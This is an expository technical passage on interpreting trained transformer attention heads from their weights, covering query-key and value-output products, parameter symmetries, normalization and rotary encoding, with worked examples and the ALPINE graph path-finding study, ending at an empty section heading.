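# Reading task structure from trained attention weights

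## What an attention head's weights contain

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or in small experiments plain numbers or the nodes of a graph) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in the network's matrices, until those scores predict the next token well. The weights stay fixed after training. An attention head moves information from one position in the sequence to another. Most transformers have many heads, and each head's learned weights form four matrices.

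Researchers usually find out what an attention head does by running the model on text and observing the head. Less often, they multiply the head's four matrices together in the right order, without running the model, and compare the result with the structure of the task, such as the edges of a graph or a list of countries and their capitals. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They credit much of the algebra to earlier papers. Their contribution was using it to analyze trained models.

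### From tokens to attention

Each of the n tokens in the vocabulary has an embedding, a column vector of d numbers. These columns form a d × n matrix E. The model starts by placing each token's embedding at that token's position in the sequence. These embeddings are the initial values of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the end, an n × d matrix U turns the vector at the last position into n output scores.

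A head acts on the residual stream in between. Write x_i for the vector at position i.

1. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn each vector into a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
2. The score between a query position i and a key position j is the dot product of query and key, (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j), which equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.
3. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that position i ends up with a set of positive attention weights that sum to one. In language models a mask leaves out later positions.
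4. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by W_O to bring it back to d numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) marks this step as optional. The formulas below omit it because W_Q can absorb any constant factor.

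Textbooks usually describe a layer with several heads as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own W_O and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

### The two products

In the first layer the vectors x are just embeddings, so all possible scores fit in one table, the query-key score matrix:

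Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E

The matrix is n by n. Entry (i, j) is the score for token i as the query and token j as the key. Row i therefore shows how high or low every key scores for token i.

The other product follows a token from its embedding through the value and output matrices to the output scores. This is the value-output matrix:

U W_O W_V E

Entry (k, j) is how much full attention to source token j raises the score of output k. Column j, the value column of token j, holds everything token j adds to the outputs when the head attends to it. The head's whole effect on the output scores is the sum of the value columns, each multiplied by the attention weight on its token. Elhage and colleagues justify treating this half separately with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output scores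 are a linear function of the tokens.

Only the products of a head's query, key and value matrices matter, because different matrices with the same products give the same output (*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, 2026).

Often the input mixes several kinds of information. A common design adds a position vector p_s to the embedding of the token at position s. With M = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score between token i at position s and token j at position t then expands into four terms:

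e_iᵀ M e_j + e_iᵀ M p_t + p_sᵀ M e_j + p_sᵀ M p_t

Each term has its own table, linking tokens to tokens, tokens to positions, positions to tokens, or positions to positions. Such a part of a weight matrix is called a block. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, kept tokens and positions in separate dimensions, so the blocks appear side by side in the trained matrix. In their first layer, only the position-to-position block grew large. A block can also cover only selected tokens, such as the part of the value-output matrix with countries as sources and capitals as outputs.

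Many papers use row vectors. This usually leaves the score matrix unchanged, with queries down the side and keys along the top, but it transposes the value-output matrix. A value column in this report is therefore a row in *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a study of path-finding in graphs, and in several other papers discussed below.

### A head with three tokens

Take the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as the vocabulary, and let the task be to name the largest number in a sequence. To keep the arithmetic visible, let E and U both be the 3 × 3 identity matrix. These weights do the job:

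```
W_Q = [ 1  1  1 ]      W_K = [ 0  2  4 ]
      [ 0  0  0 ]            [ 0  0  0 ]

W_V = [ 1  0 -1 ]      W_O = [  2 -1 ]
      [ 0  1 -1 ]            [ -1  2 ]
                             [ -1 -1 ]
```

In the score matrix W_Qᵀ W_K every row is (0, 2, 4): whatever the query, larger numbers score higher. The value-output matrix W_O W_V is:

| Output | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
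| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Each value column raises its own token and lowers the others. When the input is the sequence 1, 3, 2, the last token, 2, supplies the query.

| Token | Score | e to that power | Attention weight | Value column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 | (2, −1, −1) |
| 3 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 | (−1, −1, 2) |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 | (−1, 2, −1) |

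Multiplying each value column by its attention weight and adding the results gives (−0.95, −0.65, 1.60). The residual stream also carries the last token's embedding directly to U, which adds 1 to the score of output 2. The final scores are (−0.95, 0.35, 1.60), so the model outputs 3.

Changing the last column of W_V from (−1, −1) to (1, 0) shows what the value column contributes. Value column 3 becomes a copy of value column 1. The attention weights stay the same, with 87% of the attention still going to token 3, but the final scores are now (1.65, 0.35, −1.00) and the model outputs 1.

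Trained heads can look much like this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-head models to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One pattern dominated the score matrix and was about 620 times stronger than the next. It was nearly constant across queries and rose steadily with the key, so that each step up in the key multiplied its attention by about 3.4. The value-output matrix had large entries on its diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to (Elhage and colleagues had proposed an eigenvalue test for such copying). For source numbers below about 7, however, the largest boost can go to some other output. This hardly matters, because all four numbers fall that low in only about 0.012% of sequences. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

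### Why read weights rather than attention patterns

A head's attention pattern is the set of attention weights it computes on a particular input. These weights change with the input, as do the activations (the vectors passing through the model), so they are not weights in the sense of trained parameters. In the three-token head, changing the input from 1, 3, 2 to 1, 1, 2 raises token 2's share of the attention from 12% to 79%, though its score is 2 in both cases. An entry of the score matrix therefore doesn't determine how much attention a token receives, because that also depends on the other tokens in the input.

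*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) collects reasons for caution in interpreting attention patterns: heads often put a great deal of attention on the first token for reasons unrelated to its content, and other researchers have shown that people can deliberately manipulate explanations based on patterns. A pattern also leaves out the value columns, so it can't be used to tell the working three-token head from the broken one.

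*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) gives further reasons to study the weights. A head may do different things on different inputs, so any sample of text can miss some of these behaviors. Finding them all might require running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for outsiders when the corpus is not public. The weights determine what the head does on every input. Gross and colleagues used the score and value-output matrices to prove that a model's average accuracy over all sequences is at least 95.3%, with roughly four million times less computation than testing every sequence.

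There is also some evidence from larger models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how strongly later heads in a language model depend on a particular pair of earlier ones, then tried to predict this from the weights alone, without running the model. It found that the later heads' query weights tracked the measured dependence well (a rank correlation of 0.82), but their key and value weights did not. Outside attention, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the hidden rule behind an image classifier's labels from its weights, though they had to use a special architecture. An earlier solution had needed the dataset and a hint.

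The two products only partly describe a real model. Elhage and colleagues left out layer normalization, a rescaling step that depends on the input. In later layers, the residual stream also holds the output of earlier layers, not just embeddings. The tables are also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one value-output matrix has 2.5 billion entries. A small entry doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the connection, because another head may supply it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads.

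### Resemblance, recovery and use

Suppose an experimenter generates training data from a graph, trains a model on it, and finds that the large entries of some weight matrix fall on the graph's edges. Saying that the model has learned the graph could then mean any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the weights resemble the structure. To test it, an experimenter who already knows the graph checks whether entries on edges are larger, on average, than other entries.

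A stronger claim is that someone without the graph could recover its edges with few errors by applying a fixed rule to the weights, such as taking the largest entry in each row. Resemblance does not guarantee this, because over thousands of entries a small difference in averages can be beyond doubt while any single entry predicts an edge barely better than chance. Recovery also depends on the rule, since a flexible rule may succeed where a simple one fails. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) treats activations the same way, defining decodability relative to a family of readout methods and an error tolerance.

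The claim that the model uses the structure is causal, so if it is true, changing the relevant weights should change the output in the way the structure predicts. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that information can be decodable and still make no difference to the output. It is easy to build an equivalent case in weights. For example, we could add a fourth token to the three-token head and give it a score of −100 for every query. Its value column could hold a perfect copying pattern, but the pattern would have practically no effect in any sequence containing another token.

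Neuroscientists and philosophers make similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts notions of representation by whether an internal state carries information, holds it in a usable form, or affects behaviour. Within the last of these, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters to a behaviour from showing what the component does. The first does not establish the second, partly because other components may compensate when a researcher removes the one being studied.

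Elhelo and Geva's work on countries and capitals shows how much the claims can differ. They count a head as implementing the relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the capital is among the top-scoring outputs for its country (the top 10 in most models, the top 25 in Llama 3.1). This is a lenient test of resemblance, and nobody could recover a list of capitals from a head that only just passes. The scores nonetheless had a correlation of 0.85 with what heads produced when Llama 3.1 8B ran on actual prompts. When Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads, accuracy on capital-city questions fell from 97% to zero, while performance on other tasks held steady. Removing random heads left capital-city accuracy at 95%. For adjectives and their comparatives, the same procedure also cut accuracy on the other tasks from 92% to 63%. Removing a whole head removes everything else it does,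 so these results are stronger evidence that the task depends on the heads than that it depends on the particular entries used to select them.

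## Which parts of the weights can be compared at all

A head's four matrices hold more numbers than its behavior depends on. Take any invertible matrix A with as many rows as a query has entries. Replace W_Q by A W_Q, and replace W_K by A⁻ᵀ W_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every score stays the same:

(A W_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The value and output matrices have the same freedom, since replacing them with B W_V and W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible B, leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. As an example for the query and key matrices, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

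```
A W_Q = [ 1  1 ]      A^(-T) W_K = [  1  0 ]
        [ 0  1 ]                   [ -1  1 ]

(A W_Q)^T (A^(-T) W_K) = [ 1  0 ] [  1  0 ] = [ 1  0 ]
                         [ 1  1 ] [ -1  1 ]   [ 0  1 ]
```

One entry of each matrix has changed, but the product hasn't. If the top right entry of A were 1000, the two changed entries would be 1000 and −1000, and the product would still be the same. So a single entry of W_Q, W_K or W_V has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. It therefore makes little sense to study the third entry of a query as one might study a neuron.

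Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, puts the redundant share of the weights at 1/(2H) for a layer with H heads of the usual size, or only about 4% for 12 heads. This redundancy is spread across all the entries, so no specific 4% of them can be identified as redundant.

This freedom also shows up in practice. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of six-layer image and text classifiers that differed only in the first attention layer, which was retrained from different random starts. It measured how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights. Putting the heads in matching order still left roughly 60 to 90% of the rise. Choosing a good A and B for each head as well left 7 to 12%, so most of the apparent disagreement between these layers was a difference in coordinates.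 The rise remained when whole models were retrained on large datasets, and those models may have reached genuinely different solutions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the same freedom to rotate value and output weights, which makes a model easier to store at low precision.

The set of residual-stream directions that a single matrix reads can still be compared. Replacing W_Q with AW_Q, where A is invertible, recombines the rows of W_Q, but they still span the same subspace. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads by how much these subspaces overlap, which does not depend on the choice of A or B.

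The residual stream has no privileged basis. One can multiply everything that writes to it by an invertible matrix C and compensate with C⁻¹ in everything that reads from it, so that the model still computes the same function. Normalization layers restrict C, mostly to rotations, but a rotation is enough to change every entry of the d × d matrix W_QᵀW_K. To get a table with labeled rows and columns, one has to multiply this matrix by the embeddings on both sides, and the entries of that table don't depend on C. Likewise, W_OW_V needs the embedding matrix E on one side and the unembedding matrix U on the other.

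### Offsets in the products

Even in the finished tables, adding a constant to all of one query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores within a row. For example, the rows (0, 2, 4) and (100, 102, 104) give the same weights. Comparing entries from different rows is meaningless until one removes these constants, usually by subtracting each row's mean.

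A constant added to one key's whole column, however, does affect attention, because it raises that key's score relative to the other keys for every query. The score matrix of the three-token head consists entirely of such column constants, since every row is (0, 2, 4). Subtracting row means turns each row into (−2, 0, 2) and doesn't change how the head works. Subtracting column means would leave only zeros, and the head would attend equally to every token. Column means can still hide a pattern in which queries attend to which keys, for instance when a few keys attract attention from every query. A researcher can subtract the column means to look for that pattern, as long as the description of the head includes them as a separate term.

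Terms that depend only on the key also can't be assigned uniquely to one block. Each query has one token and one position, so adding a constant to every entry for key token j in the token-to-token block and subtracting it from every entry for j in the position-to-token block leaves all the totals unchanged.

A similar exchange affects value columns whenever two paths add to the same outputs. Let V be a head's value-output matrix, and let M be a second table that adds to the outputs according to the current token, as in the path-finding model of the next section. (This M is not the W_QᵀW_K of the previous section.) Rows are outputs:

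```
M = [ 3  0 ]      V = [ 0  2 ]
    [ 0  3 ]          [ 2  0 ]
```

M favors repeating the current token, while each value column favors the token that the head did not attend to. There is exactly one current token, and the attention weights sum to one. A constant added to a whole row of M therefore cancels against the same constant taken off that row of V. Moving 5 for output 1 and −5 for output 2 from V to M gives:

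```
M = [  8   5 ]      V = [ -5  -3 ]
    [ -5  -2 ]          [  7   5 ]
```

Suppose the current token is 1 and the head attends only to token 2. The original tables give (3, 0) + (2, 0) = (5, 0), and the new ones give (8, −5) + (−3, 5) = (5, 0). Yet both value columns now seem to favor output 2. Subtracting each row's mean, −4 and 6, restores the pattern:

```
V, each row centered = [ -1   1 ]
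                       [  1  -1 ]
```

The original V gives exactly the same table. Centering removes the amount the head adds to an output regardless of where it attends, and nothing in the weights lets us attribute that amount to one path rather than the other.

If a final softmax turns the output scores into probabilities, adding a constant to every entry in one column of the value-output matrix also has no effect on those probabilities. A researcher can then center that matrix by both row and column. The score matrix can be centered only by row, because only its row means can change without affecting the output.

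### What training selects

The starting point influences which of the many equivalent settings training reaches. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ never changes. Morrow derives this by noting that the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product, which makes both terms change at the same rate. Any imbalance between queries and keys at initialization would then last through training. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that this difference and its counterpart for values and outputs are the only such conserved quantities, apart from functions of them. For a head of size 64, the query-key difference fixes 2,080 numbers, while A has 4,096 entries, so the starting imbalance alone does not determine which equivalent setting training reaches.

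Real optimizers take finite steps and follow the rule only loosely. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent kept the size of the imbalance constant, but AdamW, the kind of optimizer used to train most language models, did not. AdamW changed the balance between queries and keys most in the earliest layer. Resetting each head to a balanced pair of matrices every 200 steps did not change the overall loss.

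Weight decay, which pulls weights toward small values, favors some pairs more definitely. In the 2 × 2 example, both pairs give the same scores, but weight decay favors the identity pair because its squared entries sum to 4, while those of the altered pair sum to 6. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that, under a penalty on the sum of squares, W_QW_Qᵀ equals W_KW_Kᵀ wherever training settles. This determines A except for a rotation, so the individual entries are still arbitrary. For example, rotating both identity matrices by 45 degrees keeps the sum of squares at 4 but makes every entry 0.71 or −0.71.

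Weight decay also affects the product. Kobayashi and colleagues show that it amounts to a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. In a simplified linear model, each singular value shrinks by the penalty strength λ, and those below λ become zero. Weight decay may therefore remove a weak connection from the trained product even though that connection was present in the data.

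This matters for theory too, since many theoretical papers train one fused matrix in place of W_QᵀW_K. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), the substitution is harmless when queries have far more dimensions than the residual stream, but queries in language models have far fewer.

Using gradients does not avoid this arbitrariness. Multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by the same constant scales their gradients in opposite directions. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that a ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change while the function stays the same.

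### What a head's behavior determines

With so much freedom in the matrices, one might doubt that behavior pins down even the products. For a single head it does. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, consider a head whose output is a single number, so that the value and output matrices reduce to one vector v. They assume an observer who can feed in any vectors at all, d numbers each, and see the exact output. The observer can then recover both v and W_QᵀW_K in two stages:

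1. Feed in sequences of one vector x. All the attention goes to the only position, so the output is vᵀx, and d such inputs reveal v.
2. Feed in sequences of two vectors, first u + z and then z, where z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With v known, the output reveals how the attention splits between the two. Inverting the softmax turns the split into a difference of scores, which is one linear equation about the row of W_QᵀW_K that belongs to z. Using d different vectors u for each of the d choices of z gives the whole matrix.

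The method works only if v is nonzero, because otherwise the attention never affects the output. It recovers the product W_QᵀW_K but not W_Q or W_K individually.

The theorem also depends on the observer being able to input any vector. If the observer could input only tokens, and each token had its own dimension, no experiment could detect a constant added to a row of the score matrix. The theorem allows inputs that are sums, such as u + z, for which the constant would not cancel.

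The same paper proves that the parameters are not unique when there are several heads. In its counterexample the heads have identical query-key products, so a value vector can be divided among them in any proportion without changing the total. But almost every possible setting of the weights gives the heads different query-key products and every matrix full rank. Under those conditions, according to a 2025 theorem restated by Tran and colleagues, two attention layers that compute the same function must have the same products, up to the order of the heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the two products as the canonical description of a head. In a trained model, though, two heads can have nearly the same query-key product, and then the model's behavior gives little evidence of what each head contributes.

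### Complications in current models

**Normalization.** Most transformers normalize a residual-stream vector before a head reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain g and adds a learned bias b. Elhage and colleagues show how to fold everything except the division into the next matrix. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones. For W_Q, W_K or W_V in the role of W:

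W · norm(x) = (W diag(g) P) x / σ(x) + W b

The reader of the weights replaces W with W diag(g) P and treats W b as a bias. The normalization before the final matrix U can be folded into U in the same way. Root-mean-square normalization, a common variant, does not subtract the mean, so P is omitted.

In the first layer, even dividing by σ is not a problem, because each token's embedding can be normalized in advance (or each combination of token and position, if the model adds position vectors). In later layers, σ varies with the input. Ignoring biases, the query's σ scales its whole row of scores, which sharpens or flattens the attention but keeps the keys in the same order. A key's σ scales only that key's scores, so it can change which key ranks first. σ also scales each value column as a whole, which preserves the order of the outputs within the column but can change the column's strength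 relative to the others.

**Biases.** Some models add a bias b_Q to the query and b_K to the key. The score then has four terms:

x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j + b_QᵀW_K x_j + x_iᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_Qᵀb_K

The last two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax and the key bias has no effect. In Morrow's training runs, the key bias's gradient was numerically zero. The query bias does have an effect, because it produces the second term, which depends only on the key and belongs in the score matrix. A value bias b_V adds W_O b_V to the residual stream no matter where the head attends, so it merges with the output bias.

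**Rotary position encoding.** Many language models add no position vectors. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between a query vector x at position s and a key vector y at position t becomes

xᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K y

where R depends only on the distance t − s, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives. There is now one score matrix for each distance. The plain product, without R, is the matrix for distance zero. In the first layer only a token and itself are at distance zero, so the model uses the diagonal of that table and never touches the rest.

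Each pair of numbers contributes a strength multiplied by the cosine of an angle that grows with the distance between the tokens. For any two tokens, the strength and starting angle can be read from the weights. At the standard speeds, in a head of size 128, the fastest pair completes a rotation about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The slow pairs therefore contribute almost the same amount at all short distances, so the plain product is a fair approximation for them.

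Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom in A, which must now commute with every rotation. A can only scale and rotate each pair, which leaves 128 free numbers for a head of size 128, down from 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that A has no other freedom, again barring exceptional weights. If several pairs turn at the same speed, A can also mix them. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom in B or the value-output matrix.

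Two of the earlier rules need to change. A constant added to a query's scores cancels only if it is the same at all distances, so centering should subtract one mean per query, taken across all the tables. Subtracting a separate mean for each table would erase a preference for near tokens over far ones. The key bias also matters now, because the rotation makes its contribution vary with distance.

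Some models also normalize each query and key before taking the dot product, dividing it by its root mean square and multiplying by learned gains. The score then depends on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths, so multiplying W_Q alone by a positive number doesn't change it. A general A does change the scores, because it stretches some queries more than others. Reading W_QᵀW_K directly would overrate tokens with long keys.

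The exact table can still be computed in the first layer by taking every token's query and key, normalizing them, applying the gains, rotating them if the model uses rotary encoding, and then taking dot products. In later layers, the lengths of the queries and keys depend on the whole input, so the raw product gives a score's size only up to an unknown factor for each query and each key. Query-key normalization doesn't change the value-output matrix.

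**Shared keys and values.** To save memory, many models let a group of query heads share one W_K and one W_V. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, for distinct heads with full-rank matrices and no rotary encoding, the only remaining freedom near a given setting is one A and one B per group. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. By Morrow's count, a layer with 64 separate heads of that size would have 1,048,576 redundant query-key numbers. Sharing reduces this to 131,072, and adding rotary encoding reduces it to 1,024.

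Each query head still has its own two products, formed with the W_K and W_V of its group, and they are as readable as before. But the heads in a group are not independent evidence. They use the same value vectors for the source token, so their value-output matrices can differ only through W_O. If several of them match the structure of a task, part of the agreement may come from the architecture.

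### Preparing the weights

The order of the steps matters, because centering a table before adding the biases or the rotation would remove the wrong constants.

1. Fold the gains, biases and mean subtraction of each normalization layer into the matrices that read from it. For a first-layer head, normalize the embeddings as well.
2. Give each query head the W_K and W_V of its group.
3. Compute queries and keys for the chosen inputs, such as all tokens or all positions. Include the query bias, and include the key bias if the model uses rotary encoding. Apply query-key normalization if the model has it.
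4. Take the dot products to get the score matrix, one for each distance under rotary encoding. Multiply U W_O W_V E for the value-output matrix.
5. Cut out the block that the question concerns. Leave out entries that the model can never use, such as keys that come after the query.
6. Subtract from each row of the score matrix its mean, taken over all remaining keys and distances. Record the column means separately if they get in the way.
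7. Subtract each row's mean from the value-output matrix, and each column's mean too if a softmax follows.
8. Center the table that represents the task, for example a graph's table of edges, in the same way before comparing the two.

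## Value columns: reading reachability in a path-finding model

ALPINE, a study of path-finding by Wang and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to predict what trained value-output matrices should look like. They derived from the training procedure which entries should grow, then trained transformers to test the prediction.

### The task and a simplified model

The data come from a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Each training sequence contains a source node, a target node, and then a path from the source to the target. For example, in "2 4 2 3 4" the source is 2, the target is 4, and the path is 2→3→4. An end marker follows the path but is ignored in the rest of this section. In a test, the model is given only the source and target and has to generate a valid path.

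Two tables are enough to solve the task. The adjacency matrix has a 1 in row k, column i if there is an edge from i to k. The reachability matrix has a 1 in row k, column t if some path leads from k to t, and every node counts as reaching itself. A path from node i to node t can go next to any node k for which both entries are 1.

Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can follow this rule almost without error by constructing the weights by hand. In their construction, the head attends only to the target, and its value matrix holds the reachability matrix. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately after the head has acted, holds the adjacency matrix. This shows that the architecture can represent the complete solution, but not whether training finds it.

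To answer that, they simplified the model. Every token has its own dimension, so E and U are identity matrices. The feed-forward layer is a single matrix M, there is no normalization, and all attention goes to the target. If the current node is i and the target is j, the score of next node k is then

M_ki + V_kj

where V is the value-output matrix. Column j of V is the value column of target j. It should have high entries for nodes that can reach j, if the model has learned reachability.

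### What training does to a value column

Let N_ijk be the number of times in the training data that the current node is i, the target is j and the next node is k. Let N_ij be the total over all k, and let p_ij(k) be the probability that the model gives to k in that situation. The training loss is

L = −Σ N_ijk log p_ij(k)

summed over i, j and k. Since p_ij(k) is a softmax of the scores, its logarithm is M_ki + V_kj minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Differentiating with respect to a single value entry gives

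∂L/∂V_kj = Σ_i N_ij p_ij(k) − Σ_i N_ijk

The first sum is how often the model would be expected to choose k on the training paths to j. The second is how often those paths really go to k. Gradient descent moves the entry in the opposite direction to the gradient, which leaves three possibilities:

1. Node j is never a target in training. Both sums are zero, and the entire value column stays where it started.
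2. Node j is a target, but no training path to j ever moves to k. The second sum is zero and the first is positive, so the entry falls. It falls ever more slowly as p_ij(k) shrinks, but nothing pushes it back up.
3. Some training path to j moves to k. If the entry is very low, the model chooses k less often than the data do, and the entry rises. It stops changing when the two counts agree.

This calculation does not use the true graph. If k can reach j but the training paths never show it, V_kj falls just as it would if k had no route to j. Raising V_kj would worsen the model's predictions on the training set.

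The same derivation works for M, with the sums running over targets instead of current nodes. As a result, training supports an edge's entry in M if the edge appears just once, on a path to any target, while an entry in V needs a path to one particular target. A training set can therefore cover every edge of a graph and still leave most of its reachability matrix unsupported.

The observed reachability matrix, as Wang and colleagues define it, has a 1 only where a node comes after the source on some training path to the target. The source itself does not count because it occupies the third place in the sequence, where the model only has to copy it from the first place, and the derivation starts with the next node. The sequence "2 4 2 3 4" therefore supports the entries for nodes 3 and 4 in value column 4, but not the entry for node 2, even though it shows a route from 2 to 4.

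Yuchen Li, Yuanzhi Li and Andrej Risteski had derived a comparable pattern for text the year before, in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023). They considered a model that fills in missing words in documents where each topic has its own words. With attention held uniform, training makes the value matrix's entries larger, on average, between words of the same topic than between words of different topics, so the entries form blocks when the words are sorted by topic. Those blocks, too, come from which words occur together in the training documents.

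### A graph with five nodes

Take the edges 1→2, 1→5, 2→3 and 3→4. Node 5 is a dead end. The training set contains each edge as a path of its own, plus the longer path 2→3→4:

```
1 2 1 2
1 5 1 5
2 3 2 3
3 4 3 4
2 4 2 3 4
```

Node 1 can reach node 4 through nodes 2 and 3, but no training path goes from node 1 to node 4, and no training path with target 4 enters node 2.

If all weights start at zero, the model initially gives each node a probability of 1/5. Three training predictions have 4 as the target, two for the move from 3 to 4 and one for the move from 2 to 3. Across these predictions, the model is therefore expected to choose each node 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 times. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 changes value column 4 as follows.

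| Node | Can it reach 4? | Expected count | Actual count | Entry after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Nodes 1 and 2, which can reach the target, get exactly the same entry as the dead end.

Now we ask the model for a path from node 1 to node 4. Two training predictions start from node 1, one to node 2 and one to node 5, so after the same step the column of M for current node 1 is (−0.4, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6). Adding value column 4 gives total scores of (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Node 4 scores highest, but node 1 has no edge to it. The correct move, node 2, scores 0, the same as node 5, which is a dead end.

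More training changes these numbers, but nodes 2 and 5 stay exactly tied because the training set contains nothing that would separate them in either column. Wang and colleagues expect real models to make both kinds of mistake when no neighbor of the current node has observed reachability to the target. The top score can then go to an arbitrary neighbor or to a node that lies on training paths to the target but isn't a neighbor.

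### Readings from trained models

Wang and colleagues first tried this on a graph with 10 nodes and three training sets. The first set contained only paths of length 1 (single edges), the second added 20% of the longer paths, and the third contained every path. The adjacency pattern appeared in M in all three cases. V changed with the training set, and each time it matched the observed reachability matrix and showed no sign of the pairs missing from it.

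The edges-only set is the most informative of the three. When every path has length 1, the only node that follows the source is the target, so the observed reachability matrix is empty off the diagonal. Although the model has seen every edge, which is enough to derive the graph's full reachability, V contains none of it.

They then trained ordinary transformers, with 120-dimensional embeddings, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Unlike the simplified model, these models learn their own attention and have normalization layers and a feed-forward layer with more than one matrix. On the 100-node and 200-node graphs, they put almost all their attention on the target when writing a path, as the simplified model assumes.

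The plain value-output matrix is not enough here, because the head's output reaches the output scores by two routes. One leads directly to U, and the other passes through the feed-forward layer. Write F for that layer, x_i for the embedding of the current node i, and z_t for what the head adds when it attends to target t:

z_t = W_O W_V x_t

Without normalization, the output scores are U(x_i + z_t + F(x_i + z_t)). F is not linear, so the current node and the target get mixed inside it. Wang and colleagues approximated F(x_i + z_t) by F(x_i) + F(z_t), which separates the two again:

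column i of M′ = U(x_i + F(x_i))

column t of V′ = U(z_t + F(z_t))

One can compute the effective value matrix V′ by passing each node's embedding through the value matrix and the feed-forward layer, without running the model on any sequences.

The scores from the separated version only approximate those from F(x_i + z_t). Their cosine similarity, averaged over all combinations of current node and target, was 0.93 on 100 nodes and between 0.87 and 0.92 on the larger graphs. Wang and colleagues consider this good, but a cosine of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the squared length unexplained, and 0.87 leaves 24%. An offset common to all outputs could also raise the cosine without affecting the predictions. The formulas omit the normalization layers too. V′ is accurate enough for comparing averages over many entries, but individual entries are less reliable.

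On the 100-node graph, M′ matched the adjacency matrix closely: all the large entries were edges, and all the edges had large entries. For V′, Wang and colleagues averaged the entries in three groups:

- pairs with observed reachability;
- pairs that are reachable in the true graph but not observed;
- pairs with no path at all.

They included only nodes numbered no higher than the target. Every edge in these graphs leads from a lower number to a higher one, so a node numbered above the target cannot reach it. Including those nodes would have let the model score well just by learning the numbering. Observed pairs had clearly higher averages on both the 100-node and 200-node graphs. The averages for reachable but unobserved pairs were almost the same as for pairs with no path.

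That matches the derivation, but the averages come from raw entries. A node that often appears in the middle of paths could have a high entry for every target. Such a node would also have many observed pairs, so it would widen the gap between the groups even if its entries did not depend on the target. Centering each row, as described in the previous section, would have removed this effect.

### Accuracy on unobserved pairs

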